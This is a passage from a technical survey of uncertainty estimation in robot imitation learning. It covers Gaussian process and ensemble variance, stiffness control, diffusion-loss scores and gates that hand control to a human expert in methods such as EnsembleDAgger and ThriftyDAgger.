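Variance has a different meaning in Gaussian mixture regression, where it is high if the expert acted differently at similar inputs. The method models the demonstrations as a mixture of Gaussian distributions over inputs and actions jointly, then computes the distribution of actions that this mixture implies for a new input.

*Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives* (Silvério, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared the variance of a Gaussian mixture with that of a Gaussian process on the same data. The mixture's variance measured variability in the demonstrations, while the Gaussian process variance measured the absence of data. Far from the data, the mixture returns the variance of its nearest component, which stays low if the expert was consistent in the region that component covers. The mixture can therefore flag a fork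 where the demonstrations diverge but miss a gravel track that they never covered, while the Gaussian process does the reverse.

Silvério and colleagues obtain both from one formula. Their model replaces the constant noise σ²I with a matrix Σ that holds the variability the mixture found at each of N reference points:

v(x) = (N/λ) (k(x, x) − k*(K + λΣ)⁻¹k*ᵀ),

where λ is a constant the designer chooses. Near the data, this variance follows the demonstrated variability. Far away, it approaches N/λ times the prior variance. In their robot tests, N was 500 and both λ and the prior variance were 1, so the limit was 500.

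A high variance does not show which kind of uncertainty caused it, and an abstaining policy needs this distinction to choose the right remedy. Silvério and colleagues suggest choosing the model's constants so that the variance far from the training data is much larger than any variability the robot's workspace allows.

Arduengo and colleagues let the noise level depend on the input instead of holding it constant. They fit an ordinary Gaussian process, estimate the noise from its errors, and then fit a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of that noise. This suits tasks where the start and end positions are tightly constrained but the path between them is not. A gate could use the noise estimate as a separate quantity, but the mean at the fork would still be the average of left and right.

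*Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model for Robotic Policy Imitation* (Pignat and Calinon, 2019) illustrates that failure with demonstrations that pass an obstacle on either side. A policy that follows the average command hits the obstacle, while one that samples from the full mixture gets past it. Pignat and Calinon also average over many plausible mixtures instead of using only the best-fitting one, which multiplies the variance within each component by a factor that grows with distance from the data. The resulting policy can represent both routes and still become uncertain in unfamiliar places.

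### Lower stiffness when uncertain

A robot arm can respond to the variance on a continuous scale instead of comparing it with one threshold. Under impedance control, the arm behaves as if a spring connected its hand to a moving target point. The spring's stiffness K_s is how hard it pulls per centimetre of distance. A stiff arm follows the target closely and pushes hard against obstacles, while a compliant arm yields to them.

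In ILoSA, the distance to the target and the stiffness are both Gaussian process predictions based on the hand's position. When the variance v exceeds a fraction θ of its maximum v_max, the controller replaces the stiffness with

K_s × (1 − v/v_max) / (1 − θ).

The factor is 1 at the threshold and falls linearly to 0 at maximum variance. With θ = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, as in the worked example, the arm keeps 73% of its stiffness at a distance of 1 and under 4% at a distance of 2. With ℓ = 3, it keeps full stiffness at both distances. Franzese and colleagues regard the limp arm as a non-verbal request for someone to teach it or move it back.

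Silvério and colleagues instead calculate the stiffness as part of an optimal controller, which minimises the squared distance from the predicted position, weighted by the inverse of the variance, plus a penalty on effort. For one axis and a unit mass, the stiffness is proportional to 1/√v, where v is the variance, so it halves when the variance quadruples and never reaches exactly zero.

They tested this on a KUKA arm that received a paint roller from a person and then painted a board. They taught the two subtasks separately, with seven and five demonstrations, and fitted a model to each. The arm's command was the average of the two models' commands, weighted by their inverse variances:

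u = (v₁⁻¹u₁ + v₂⁻¹u₂) / (v₁⁻¹ + v₂⁻¹).

Near the board, the painting model dominated. When the person's hand was between the two work areas, both variances were high, the forces were small and the person could easily move the arm. The stiffness changed as intended during the test, which covered one task of about two minutes. The test did not measure whether this prevented accidents, and it included no comparison with a constant stiffness.

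*Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses variance-regulated stiffness in a more recent system for restocking supermarket shelves. When the variance rises towards a threshold, the arm loses stiffness and stalls, and the teacher can push it to the right place. The system then adds the new positions to its training data. The study with 16 participants compared two ways of teaching the task, so it does not show how much the stiffness rule contributed.

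### A pull back towards the demonstrations

The variance also gives a direction. Its gradient ∇v points towards the steepest increase in variance, so the opposite direction leads back towards demonstrated states. Franzese and colleagues add a force

f = −α∇v,

where α is a scaling factor that keeps the force below a set limit. Around a demonstrated path, the variance forms a valley, and this force pushes the hand downhill. Several demonstrations at different heights make the valley wider, so the arm moves more freely between them.

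They tested the pull on a Franka-Emika Panda arm that removed a plug from its socket and carried it to a goal. During the test, they applied a random disturbance that changed every 0.2 seconds and averaged 10 newtons on each axis. The arm ended an average of 3.3 cm from the goal with the pull and 33.7 cm without it, and three of the five runs without it diverged. They switched only the pull on and off, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the lower stiffness.

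In another test, fifteen non-experts taught the arm to insert a plug, and all succeeded after an average of about a minute and a half of training. None of their corrections required a new data point, which Franzese and colleagues take as a sign that the arm never left the demonstrated region. The result therefore supports the teaching method more than the safeguards for unfamiliar positions.

Mészáros and colleagues apply the same idea to the target position:

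x_target = x + γ(x)Δx(x) − α∇v(x),

where Δx is the learned movement and γ is a learned speed factor. Their arm had to pick up an object without stopping. They trained one policy with the pull and one without, and ran each 20 times per condition. The success rate was 95% with the pull and 45% without it. When they also shifted the starting position, the rates were 100% and 50%. Training took 70 seconds with the pull and 218 seconds without.

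The size of this effect is uncertain because each version was a single trained policy. In a separate test of five policies that all used the pull, success rates ranged from 50% to 100%, partly because the gripper took between 0.56 and 1.54 seconds to close. Some of the difference between 95% and 45% may therefore be due to chance. The distance from the demonstrated path depends less on the gripper, and it was also smaller with the pull, at 2.3 cm compared with 5.1 cm.

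They also placed the object in 20 new locations. The arm succeeded in 13, and in three more it succeeded after a person guided it into the familiar region, as the design intended. The other four runs failed. In two of them, the object started higher than in the demonstration. After picking it up, the arm got stuck against the table because the learned path lay below its current position. The input contained only the hand's position relative to a reference point, so the variance could not reflect the table. The pull towards the demonstrated path would also have pointed downwards.

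The raw gradient also gives almost no pull toward the data when the arm is far from it, because the variance is nearly flat there. In the worked example with ℓ = 1, the gradient's size is 0.77 at a distance of 0.5, peaks at 0.85 near 0.7, and falls to 0.07 at 2 and 0.0007 at 3.

Winter and colleagues therefore use only the gradient's direction and make the return speed proportional to the variance. They still report that recovery can become infeasible very far from the data. Their complete controller blends three commands:

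u = (1 − g)(1 − v) u_learned + (1 − g) v u_return + g u_goal.

Here v is the variance, which lies between 0 and 1, and g is the kernel value between the current state and the most similar demonstrated goal. Far from any goal, a variance of 0.64 gives the return command 64% of the weight and the learned command 36%. As the variance rises, control shifts gradually from the learned command to the return command, which serves as the fallback by moving the system towards familiar states.

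They tested the controller on two real-arm tasks: grasping a sphere and carrying it to a goal, and placing a piece of imitation fish on a tray. Each version made 20 attempts at each task.

| Version | Sphere: success | Sphere: collisions | Fish: success | Fish: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 0% | 16 | 0% | 7 |
| With return command | 55% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| With goal command | 5% | 16 | 20% | 3 |
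| With both | 100% | 0 | 95% | 0 |

The return command eliminated collisions in both tasks, but without the goal command it never completed the fish task. Winter and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters for the full controller and used them for the simpler versions too, so the low success rates of those versions probably exaggerate their weakness.

The return command can change only what the arm controls, so if the unfamiliar part of the input is a contact force or the shape of the fish, moving the hand may not make the input familiar again. Winter and colleagues report that in such cases the arm often stalls or oscillates near the demonstrations.

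### The cost of exact inference

Exact Gaussian process regression on n training points requires factorising or inverting the n × n matrix K + σ²I. Computation time grows as n³, so doubling the data makes it about eight times longer. Storage grows as n². After factorisation, predicting the mean at a new input takes about n operations, and predicting the variance takes about n².

A Gaussian process is manageable for short arm movements. Winter and colleagues kept 500 points from each set of demonstrations in a handwriting benchmark, and their complete controller took 0.4 milliseconds per decision. Success stopped improving at about 250 points. DAVE-2's 72 hours of driving would be far too much data, because ten images a second gives about 2.6 million points, and the covariance matrix alone would fill about 54 terabytes in double precision.

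The simplest approximation is to discard data. With fixed hyperparameters, removing points never lowers the variance, so the gate stops the robot more often, possibly in places that the expert demonstrated.

Other sparse approximations summarise all n points with a smaller number m of representative inputs, called inducing points. Training takes roughly nm² operations, and computing each variance takes about m². With 500 inducing points, training on DAVE-2's data would take about 6.5 × 10¹¹ operations instead of more than 10¹⁹.

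Approximating a Gaussian process with inducing points can change its variance as well as its speed. In many current versions, the variance returns to its prior value away from the inducing points, so a demonstrated bend looks unfamiliar if no inducing point represents it.

Some older versions make the opposite, more dangerous error. They treat the policy as a weighted sum of m kernel functions, each centred on an inducing point. Far from all of these points, every possible sum is close to zero, so the variance is too. In the worked example with ℓ = 1 and one inducing point at 0, the variance at a distance of 2 would be about 0.0002 instead of 0.98, and the gate would let the policy act where it has no data.

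Ajanović and colleagues avoid the matrix inverse differently. Their kernel is 1 for the most similar stored state and 0 for all others, so K becomes the identity matrix and the prediction is the action stored with that nearest state. Putting these values directly into the noise-free variance formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 for every input, so a useful score must retain the underlying similarity, which falls with distance.

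A Gaussian process on camera images also needs a meaningful distance between images, which none of these approximations provides. Winter and colleagues reduced each image of the fish to two measurements and gave those to the Gaussian process. Larger models need learned features to define the distance, and the variance is then only as informative as those features.

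## Disagreement among trained models

An ensemble can estimate uncertainty directly from camera images, without a hand-chosen kernel. The designer trains several networks separately on the same demonstrations and runs all of them on each new image. The spread of their commands is the uncertainty score.

### Why the networks agree near the data

Each network starts from random weights, so the networks give unrelated commands before training. Training moves all of them towards the expert's command on the images in the data set, but on other images each network's command can still depend partly on its initial weights.

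For extremely wide networks trained on squared error in very small steps, theory gives the result exactly. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, set out the general formula. With a single training example, in which the expert gave the command y at the input x₁, it becomes

f(x) = f₀(x) + r(x) (y − f₀(x₁)).

Here f₀ is the untrained network, and r(x) is the share of the correction at x₁ that carries over to x. At x₁, r(x) is 1, so every network outputs y. Where r(x) is close to 0, each network still outputs roughly its random initial command.

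Suppose the expert steered 0.1 for a training image, and two untrained networks output 0.3 and −0.2. Training corrects these outputs by −0.2 and +0.3. On a similar image, the networks might output 0.32 and −0.22 before training. With r = 0.95, 95% of each correction carries over, so they output 0.13 and 0.065 after training. On a very different image, they might output 0.4 and −0.3 before training. With r = 0.1, they output 0.38 and −0.27 after training, so they would steer in opposite directions.

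An ensemble therefore still contains a measure of similarity, r(x), but the network's architecture determines this measure, rather than a person's judgement of which roads are alike. Training doesn't force the networks to differ on unfamiliar images, so they can agree on a wrong command.

### The variance of five steering commands

For M networks with commands π₁(o) to π_M(o) and mean command π̄(o), the score is the variance

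v(o) = (1/M) Σ (πᵢ(o) − π̄(o))².

The table gives three invented cases for the small car, with five networks.

| Situation | Commands | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar road | 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.00004 |
| New road | 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.052 |
| Well-trained fork | −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |

The mean command is 0.1 in all three cases, so the action alone doesn't distinguish them. A variance threshold of 0.01 lets the car drive on the familiar road and blocks it on the new one. It also blocks the car at the fork. Blocking the mean command there is right, because 0.1 follows neither branch, but the high variance doesn't come from missing data, since the expert demonstrated both branches many times.

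### Random starts, resampled data and dropout

The networks must differ before they can disagree. Random initial weights are one source of difference. Another is bootstrap resampling, also called bagging, which gives each network its own data set by drawing N examples with replacement from the original N. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%, so each network is trained on about 63% of the distinct examples.

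*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) reports that random initialisation and a random order of the data were enough in practice, and that bootstrapped networks can be worse because of the examples they miss. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) found that bagging lowered the accuracy of an ensemble's averaged prediction compared with random initialisation alone. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) adds that a bagged ensemble may even do worse than one network trained on all the data. But a gate also needs the networks to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so a loss of accuracy may be acceptable if resampling produces that disagreement.

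Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative that requires training and storing only one network. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version continues to do this after training. The same image passes through the network several times with different units off, and the variance of the resulting commands is the uncertainty score. Every decision therefore still takes several passes.

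Dropout samples, however, may not make diverse enough predictions, because they can compute similar functions even when their weights are quite different. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that separately initialised networks reach distinctly different functions.

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) compared a ten-network ensemble and dropout with a Gaussian process on a one-dimensional curve with eight training points. The ensemble's uncertainty looked more like the Gaussian process's than dropout's did. The ensemble needed 300 passes through the data, and dropout needed 2,400. They judged the match by eye, after rescaling each method's standard deviations to the same total. The test therefore supports the shape of the ensemble's uncertainty but not its size, and a variance threshold chosen for a Gaussian process would not carry over to an ensemble.

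### How far the Gaussian process analogy holds

In the limit of infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, the commands of an infinite ensemble do follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Its variance depends on two kernels. The first, k, is the covariance between the outputs of untrained networks. The second, the neural tangent kernel Θ, measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The variance at a new input x is

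v(x) = k(x, x) − 2Θ*ᵀΘ⁻¹k* + Θ*ᵀΘ⁻¹KΘ⁻¹Θ*,

where K and Θ are the tables of kernel values between the training inputs, and k* and Θ* list the values between x and each training input. If one kernel is a multiple of the other, this reduces to k(x, x) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*, the Gaussian process variance without noise.

For an ordinary network with all its layers trained, the two kernels are not multiples of each other. The ensemble's predictions are Gaussian, but their variance is not what Bayes' rule would give for any Gaussian process prior. He et al. restore the Bayesian interpretation by adding a fixed random function to each network before training, which supplies the missing initial variance. They prove that the modified ensemble makes more conservative predictions than a standard one in the same limit.

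Like the Gaussian process variance, the formula contains no expert commands. In random network distillation, one network learns to copy the outputs of another network that has random, fixed weights, and its error on a new input serves as a novelty score. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the infinite-width limit, the expected squared error, suitably scaled, equals the variance of an ensemble trained on the real task. The proof applies to networks whose internal features don't change during training, while practical networks learn their features from the data. Random network distillation is thus another substitute for an ensemble that takes less computation. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) also estimates ensemble variance with a single model.

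A small ensemble also gives a noisy estimate of the variance. Zanger and colleagues show that, in the same limit, the variance across M networks (with M − 1 as the divisor) follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. At any given input, the chance of getting less than a quarter of the true variance is therefore about 9% with five networks and about 1.3% with ten. A gate can thus miss an unfamiliar road because its five networks happened to start with similar outputs there.

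### EnsembleDAgger's two rules

SafeDAgger's gate predicts whether the learned policy would disagree with the expert. Menda and colleagues argue that agreement is not enough, because a policy can match the expert by chance in a state it knows nothing about. Their algorithm, EnsembleDAgger, lets the learned policy act during training only if it passes two tests:

- The discrepancy rule requires the squared distance between the ensemble's mean action and the expert's action to be at most τ.
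- The doubt rule requires the variance of the ensemble's actions to be at most χ.

If either test fails, the expert acts.

Suppose τ and χ are both 0.01 for the small car. If the expert happens to steer 0.1 on the new road in the table, the discrepancy is 0, and only the doubt rule keeps the policy from driving. On the familiar road, the expert might steer 0.4 to avoid a pothole that the networks do not respond to. The variance is still 0.00004, but the discrepancy is 0.09, so the expert takes control under the discrepancy rule.

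If χ is very large, the combined rule reduces to an ideal version of SafeDAgger's gate that compares the policy's action with the expert's true action instead of predicting the difference. If τ is very large, only the doubt rule has any effect. Once the expert is no longer available, the doubt rule is the only one that can be used, because the discrepancy rule needs the expert's action.

*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, merged the two requirements into one. It lets the policy act if a large enough share of the policy's dropout samples falls within a set distance of the expert's action. In one test, a simulated car had to leave a room using noisy distance measurements, while the expert knew the car's exact position. Under this rule, the policy and expert together drove as safely as the expert alone, and the policy learned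 faster than under the other rules.

### The pendulum and HalfCheetah tests

Menda and colleagues first used an inverted pendulum because its state has only two variables, angle and angular velocity, which made it possible to map where each rule lets the policy act. The policy was an ensemble of ten networks. To compare the rules fairly, they adjusted τ and χ before each round of training until both rules permitted the same fraction of states on a grid.

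The doubt rule let the policy act in states close to those the expert had labelled. The discrepancy rule let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where its action happened to match the expert's. Under the doubt rule, the policy kept control until it reached the edge of the familiar region, then handed control to the expert, which produced new and useful labels. After training, it could balance the pendulum alone from a much larger set of starting states.

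A second pendulum test used thresholds fixed in advance and repeated six rounds of training 30 times. With χ = 0.001, none of the 180 runs left the region from which the expert could recover. The discrepancy rule had failures at both settings, and the stricter setting reduced them but impaired learning. The permitted regions were not equal this time, because the discrepancy rule let the policy act in many times more states. That probably explains part of its higher failure rate, but not why the policy also learned more slowly.

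HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 18 inputs and 6 outputs. The policy was an ensemble of five small networks, and each of seven rounds added one run of up to 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds each for the doubt rule and the discrepancy rule, and five pairs of thresholds for the two combined, with 100 repetitions per setting. They measured the learned policy's performance alone and its joint performance with the expert during training. For the same loss in joint performance, the doubt rule produced a better policy than the discrepancy rule.

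The combined rule was the most cautious and always improved joint performance. The learned policy improved slightly over the doubt rule alone at one pair of thresholds, but not at every pair. HalfCheetah has no defined failure states, so the joint score is only a proxy for safety.

These results support using ensemble variance, since the doubt rule did better without the expert's action than a rule that used it at every step. But the inputs were short lists of exact measurements, not images. Menda and colleagues also assume that unfamiliar states tend to be closer to failure and that the expert usually acts the same way in a given state.

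### Several valid actions

The fork violates the second assumption, and an ensemble's behavior there depends on the type of network. Networks trained on squared error fail in the same way as a Gaussian process. With plenty of data, they all learn the average command, so the variance across them is close to zero and the gate does not stop the car.

Networks that can represent both branches may each output only one, as in the third row of the table. If each network outputs one of the two branches at random, all five agree in one case out of 16. The variance then drops to zero, so the score can jump from one step to the next.

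Changing the threshold doesn't solve this, because the fork scores higher than the new road when it should score lower. The threshold must be at least 0.24 to let the car through the fork, and the new road, at 0.052, then passes as well.

### A diffusion policy's own loss as the score

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) replaces disagreement with a score from a single diffusion policy. During training, a diffusion policy receives an expert action with random noise added and learns to predict that noise. To act, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, so where an expert might take either of two actions, it can produce one of them instead of their average.

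The score reuses this training task. After the policy has generated an action a for the observation o, the system adds fresh noise to the action and measures how well the network recovers it:

L(o, a) = average of ‖f − f_θ(o, √αₜ a + √(1 − αₜ) ε, t)‖².

Here ε is the noise, t is the noise level, αₜ sets how much of the action remains at that level, f is the correct answer, and f_θ is the network's answer. Lee and colleagues average over 512 random choices of ε and t.

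At the fork, suppose the policy picks 0.5 and the noise moves it to 0.55. A well-trained network has learned that actions here lie near −0.5 or 0.5, so it correctly estimates the noise as 0.05 and the loss is small. The same holds for the left branch. If the action were 0 and the noise moved it to 0.05, the network would treat 0.5 as the original action and estimate the noise as −0.45, giving a squared error of 0.25. These figures leave out the scaling by αₜ and consider only small noise. The score therefore flags the average of the two branches but neither branch itself.

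The gate calls the expert when the loss exceeds a high quantile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th percentile, for one or two steps in a row.

To test the score, Lee and colleagues trained policies that succeeded about half the time and ran each for 100 simulated episodes without help. They then checked whether the gate would have called the expert in the failed episodes. The comparison ensemble had five diffusion policies. The table shows the results with camera images.

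| Task | Diffusion loss: failures flagged | Diffusion loss: successes not flagged | Ensemble: failures flagged | Ensemble: successes not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 77% | 81% | 31% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83% | 92% | 100% | 11% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% | 52% | 29% | 90% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 82% | 22% | 27% |

In the two-expert version of the pushing task, one expert preferred to rotate the object clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The ensemble missed 71% of the failures, although conflicting demonstrations might be expected to cause false alarms instead. Lee and colleagues suggest that these demonstrations already produce high variance on the training data, which makes the gate insensitive to unfamiliar states. This matches the fork example, where a threshold high enough to accept the fork also accepts the new road. The diffusion loss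 caught every failure but also flagged almost half of the successes.

The ensemble also did badly with only one expert, so the existence of several valid actions can't fully explain its poor results. In the charger task it flagged 73% of the successes and only 22% of the failures, which is worse than random. Each member was a diffusion policy that generates its actions from random noise, so part of the variance came from sampling rather than disagreement between models. The comparison doesn't show how an ensemble of deterministic networks, as in EnsembleDAgger, would have done.

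Better alarms also led to better training data. With the same number of demonstrations, the final policy plugged in the charger in 84% of episodes, compared with 37% for the ensemble-gated version and 49% for plain cloning. With two pushing experts, the rates were 79%, 59% and 71%, respectively. Two tests on a real arm compared the method only with cloning. Success rose from 60% to 80% in stacking and from 80% to 95% in loading bread into a toaster, but with 20 attempts each, these are differences of only four and three attempts. On the pushing task, one round of training, threshold setting and inference took 0.54 hours with a single policy, about an eighth of the ensemble's time.

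Like ensemble variance, the diffusion loss isn't guaranteed to be high on unfamiliar inputs, because training makes it low on the demonstrations without making it high elsewhere. The evidence for using it therefore comes from experiments like these.

### Dropout takeovers in simulated driving

Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, applied dropout to a policy that drove from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. Their method, UAIL, passes each image through the network 20 times. It combines the spread of the resulting commands with the change in their distribution since the previous step, then sums the result over a short window. If the sum exceeds a threshold, a human driver takes over.

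Twelve people drove for a total of two hours under each of three conditions. Drivers and policy broke fewer driving rules with UAIL (13.8%) than when the policy took control at random (20.1%) or when the computer added noise to the human's steering (19.5%). In the training town, the resulting policies completed 74% of intersection tests with UAIL, 58% with random takeovers and 73% with added noise. In a new town, they completed 61%, 44% and 51%, respectively. Takeovers at uncertain moments thus produced more useful data than random ones, although added noise did nearly as well in the training town.

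The score was only slightly higher in the new town, with a median of 0.820 compared with 0.788 in the training town, a rise of about 4%. Unseen weather raised it by about 3%. The manoeuvre made a larger difference. In the training town, with familiar weather and other traffic, the median was 0.739 for following the road and 0.854 for a right turn. Medians may not reflect high scores on a few frames, and the score did predict infractions better than the spread of the commands alone. Still, it seems to have responded more to difficult driving than to unfamiliar places, as the safety policy did in SafeDAgger's sample images.

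*DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) uses dropout to choose which states the expert labels after a run. In a car-racing game, labelling the 20% of states with the highest variance led to a successful lap in all five trials, compared with two of five when the 20% were chosen at random. The method reduces labelling but doesn't make the driving safer, because nobody takes over the car during a run.

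### Disagreement as a training penalty

Training can also use disagreement to keep a policy in familiar states. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, train five bootstrapped networks on the demonstrations, then train a separate policy to copy the expert on demonstrated states and avoid actions on which the five networks disagree. The policy learns to avoid these actions through reinforcement learning, using penalties from its own trial runs. An action's penalty is +1 if the variance of the networks' outputs exceeds the 98th percentile found on the demonstrations, and −1 otherwise.

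The method, called DRIL, needs no further help from the expert. Brantley and colleagues prove the bound

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 3uκεT,

where ε is how far training falls short of the best achievable objective, and u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost. The coefficient κ compares how much more often a policy can visit familiar states than the expert does with the lowest variance found outside them. In the example that Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth, κ is at most 12. With T = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the extra cost is then at most 7.2, compared with 40 for cloning. If the five networks agree in an unfamiliar state that the policy can reach, the lowest variance is zero and the bound gives no protection.

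With three demonstrations, DRIL scored 287 in the Atari game Breakout, where cloning scored 2.7, and 556 in Space Invaders, where cloning scored 257. It made little difference on most of six continuous-control tasks, where cloning already did well. Replacing the ensemble with dropout worked about as well, scoring 205 in Breakout and 581 in Space Invaders. Using the raw variance as the penalty reduced the Breakout score to 71. Brantley and colleagues suggest that when every step is penalized, the policy can reduce its total penalty by ending the game early. The trial runs also take the policy into the unfamiliar states it must learn to avoid, which would be dangerous on a road.

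## Why an unfamiliar state need not be a dangerous one

An ensemble's variance measures how weakly the training data determine the action, not whether the action will cause harm. Menda and colleagues argue explicitly for a link between the two, and their argument depends on how experts behave around danger.

### The argument from avoidance

They illustrate it with a robot near a wall. Close to the wall, even a small deviation from the expert's action can cause a collision, while further away a larger one does no harm. An ideal gate would therefore tolerate less deviation near failure states. But a robot without a model of its surroundings can't measure its distance from failure, so the argument replaces that distance with the ensemble's variance:

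1. Experts prefer paths that avoid failure states and rarely go near them. States unlike the demonstrated ones therefore tend to lie closer to failure.
2. The ensemble's variance is high in states unlike the demonstrated ones, so it can stand in for nearness to failure.
3. To limit the probability of failure, the gate must limit how far the robot's action may deviate from the expert's.
4. This limit should be tighter near failure states.
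5. The limit should therefore become tighter as the variance rises.

Menda and colleagues tried a limit inversely proportional to the variance, but settled on two fixed thresholds because they are easier to interpret. Once the expert is unavailable, only the variance threshold applies, so the gate relies entirely on the claim that unfamiliar states are closer to failure.

### What an expert's absence reveals

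An expert may stay away from a place for reasons unrelated to danger. A driver may never enter a car park beside the road because the route doesn't go there. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer what is forbidden from what experts avoid, but they count avoidance as evidence only where the avoided behaviour would have earned more reward. For example, if a driver takes a longer route to avoid crossing a field, there is probably something wrong with the field. Kim, Swamy and colleagues warn that if the demonstrations aren't varied enough, the inferred constraint can forbid everything the expert didn't do. Demonstrations of several tasks help, because a harmless place that is off the route for one task may be on the route for another.

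A small example in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) shows how little safe demonstrations reveal by themselves. A grid of 25 cells, each either safe or unsafe, has about 34 million possible safety maps. Four safe demonstrations reduce these to 256. If each demonstration also took the shortest safe path, every shorter path must cross an unsafe cell, and only three maps remain. Chou and colleagues also prove that such demonstrations can establish danger only in the outer shell of an unsafe region, which is no thicker than the distance the system can move in one step.

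The argument for ensemble variance, however, requires only that unfamiliar states tend to be more dangerous, and there is evidence of this in driving. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) expect a policy to do badly in unfamiliar regions because it has few examples there and because experts tend to avoid places that are risky in themselves. They trained an ensemble to weave a simulated car between stationary ones, then started the car in states with variance above or below a threshold. From high-variance states, the car had 7.5 collisions per kilometre and left the road 12.1 times per kilometre. From low-variance states, both rates were 0.6 per kilometre.

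This comparison probably makes the score look better than it is. The starting positions covered a strip 12 metres wide, but the two lanes together measured only 6 metres, so some of the unfamiliar starts were presumably already off the road. The policy's seven inputs also included the distances to the nearest obstacles and lane edges, so an unusual input in this task was often an unusually small distance from something dangerous. The same is not generally true of unusual camera images.

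### Four combinations of familiarity and danger

Familiarity and danger can vary independently, as in these cases for the small car.

| Situation | Score | Gate's decision | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, driven on every lap | Low | Act | Act |
| Narrow gap between two posts, driven on every lap | Low | Act | Depends on how precisely the policy steers |
| Familiar route past a newly painted wall | High | Block | Act |
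| Gravel track beside a ditch, never driven | High | Block | Block |

Suppose the car's sideways error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm everywhere on the demonstrated route. On the open road, the car has 20 cm to spare on each side and practically never hits anything. Between the posts, it has 2 cm on each side, and the error exceeds that about 4.6% of the time. Under the 2% rule for stopping, the car should drive on the open road and stop at the posts. But the driver demonstrated both places equally often, so the score can be the same at both, in which case no threshold separates them.

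A limit on deviation that loosens as the variance falls would make this worse, because more laps through the gap lower the variance there and so loosen the limit where the car has the least room. The doubt rule alone doesn't limit deviation in familiar states, so it can still lead to unsafe states, as Menda and colleagues acknowledge.

The painted wall causes the opposite error, because a score computed from raw images responds to any visible change, even one that doesn't affect the steering. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore looks for anomalies in the policy's internal features, on the grounds that these indicate failure better than unusual raw images do. But training a policy to choose the right action doesn't necessarily remove irrelevant details from its features. In an example from *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), a distribution-shift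 detector reacted to both the raw images and the features of an ordinarily trained policy, which indicates that the features still encoded colour.

### Bottleneck states

In their conclusion, Menda and colleagues concede the problem with the narrow gap. They expect their assumption to hold where the expert keeps a margin of safety, but note that some environments have "bottleneck" states, where the expert must often pass close to unsafe states to reach the goal. They suggest that future work relax the "conflation of safety and familiarity".

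Bottlenecks are common in robot manipulation because many tasks end in a precise movement. A robot that threads a ring over a peg must bring the two within millimetres of each other in every successful demonstration. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of bringing a fork to a person's mouth and placing an object on a crowded shelf. The expert enters such states because the task requires it, so their presence in the demonstrations is not evidence that there is room for error.

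Disagreement with the expert doesn't identify bottlenecks either. Hoque and colleagues point out that a large difference between the robot's action and the human's may be harmless while the gripper moves through free space, but not while it is trying to grasp something.

### ThriftyDAgger's estimate of risk

Hoque and colleagues keep ensemble variance as a measure of novelty and add a second score for the chance that the policy will finish the task. Novelty is the variance across five networks trained on resampled demonstrations, averaged over the components of the action. The second score comes from a Q-function, a learned function that estimates the long-run result of taking an action a in a state s and following the policy π afterwards. The training target is

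Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a goal state, and γ Q(s′, π(s′)) otherwise,

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Estimates of success therefore spread backwards from the goal, one step at a time. Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999, so even a goal 175 steps away loses less than 2% of its value. If the policy reaches the goal in seven runs out of ten from a given state, Q is close to 0.7 there. The risk is

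Risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s)),

or about 0.3 in this example.

While the robot is in control, the gate hands over to the human if

Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s) > β_h.

While the human is in control, the gate returns control to the robot if

‖π(s) − π_h(s)‖² < δ_r and Risk(s) < β_r,

where π_h(s) is the human's action. Because β_r is lower than β_h, the robot must look clearly safe before it resumes, which prevents control from switching back and forth around a single threshold. The comparison with the human's action serves as a rough check that the robot is back in familiar territory. This return rule works only if a human is acting, so a robot whose fallback is to stop would need another one. Hoque and colleagues derive the thresholds from data and a requested rate of interventions.

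High novelty triggers a handover by itself, so the risk estimate affects the decision only when novelty is low. Hoque and colleagues explain that the Q-function is also a learned model, so it is reliable only near the states it was trained on. On the gravel track, a Q-function trained on tarmac might return 0.95 for no good reason, but that value can't override the novelty score.

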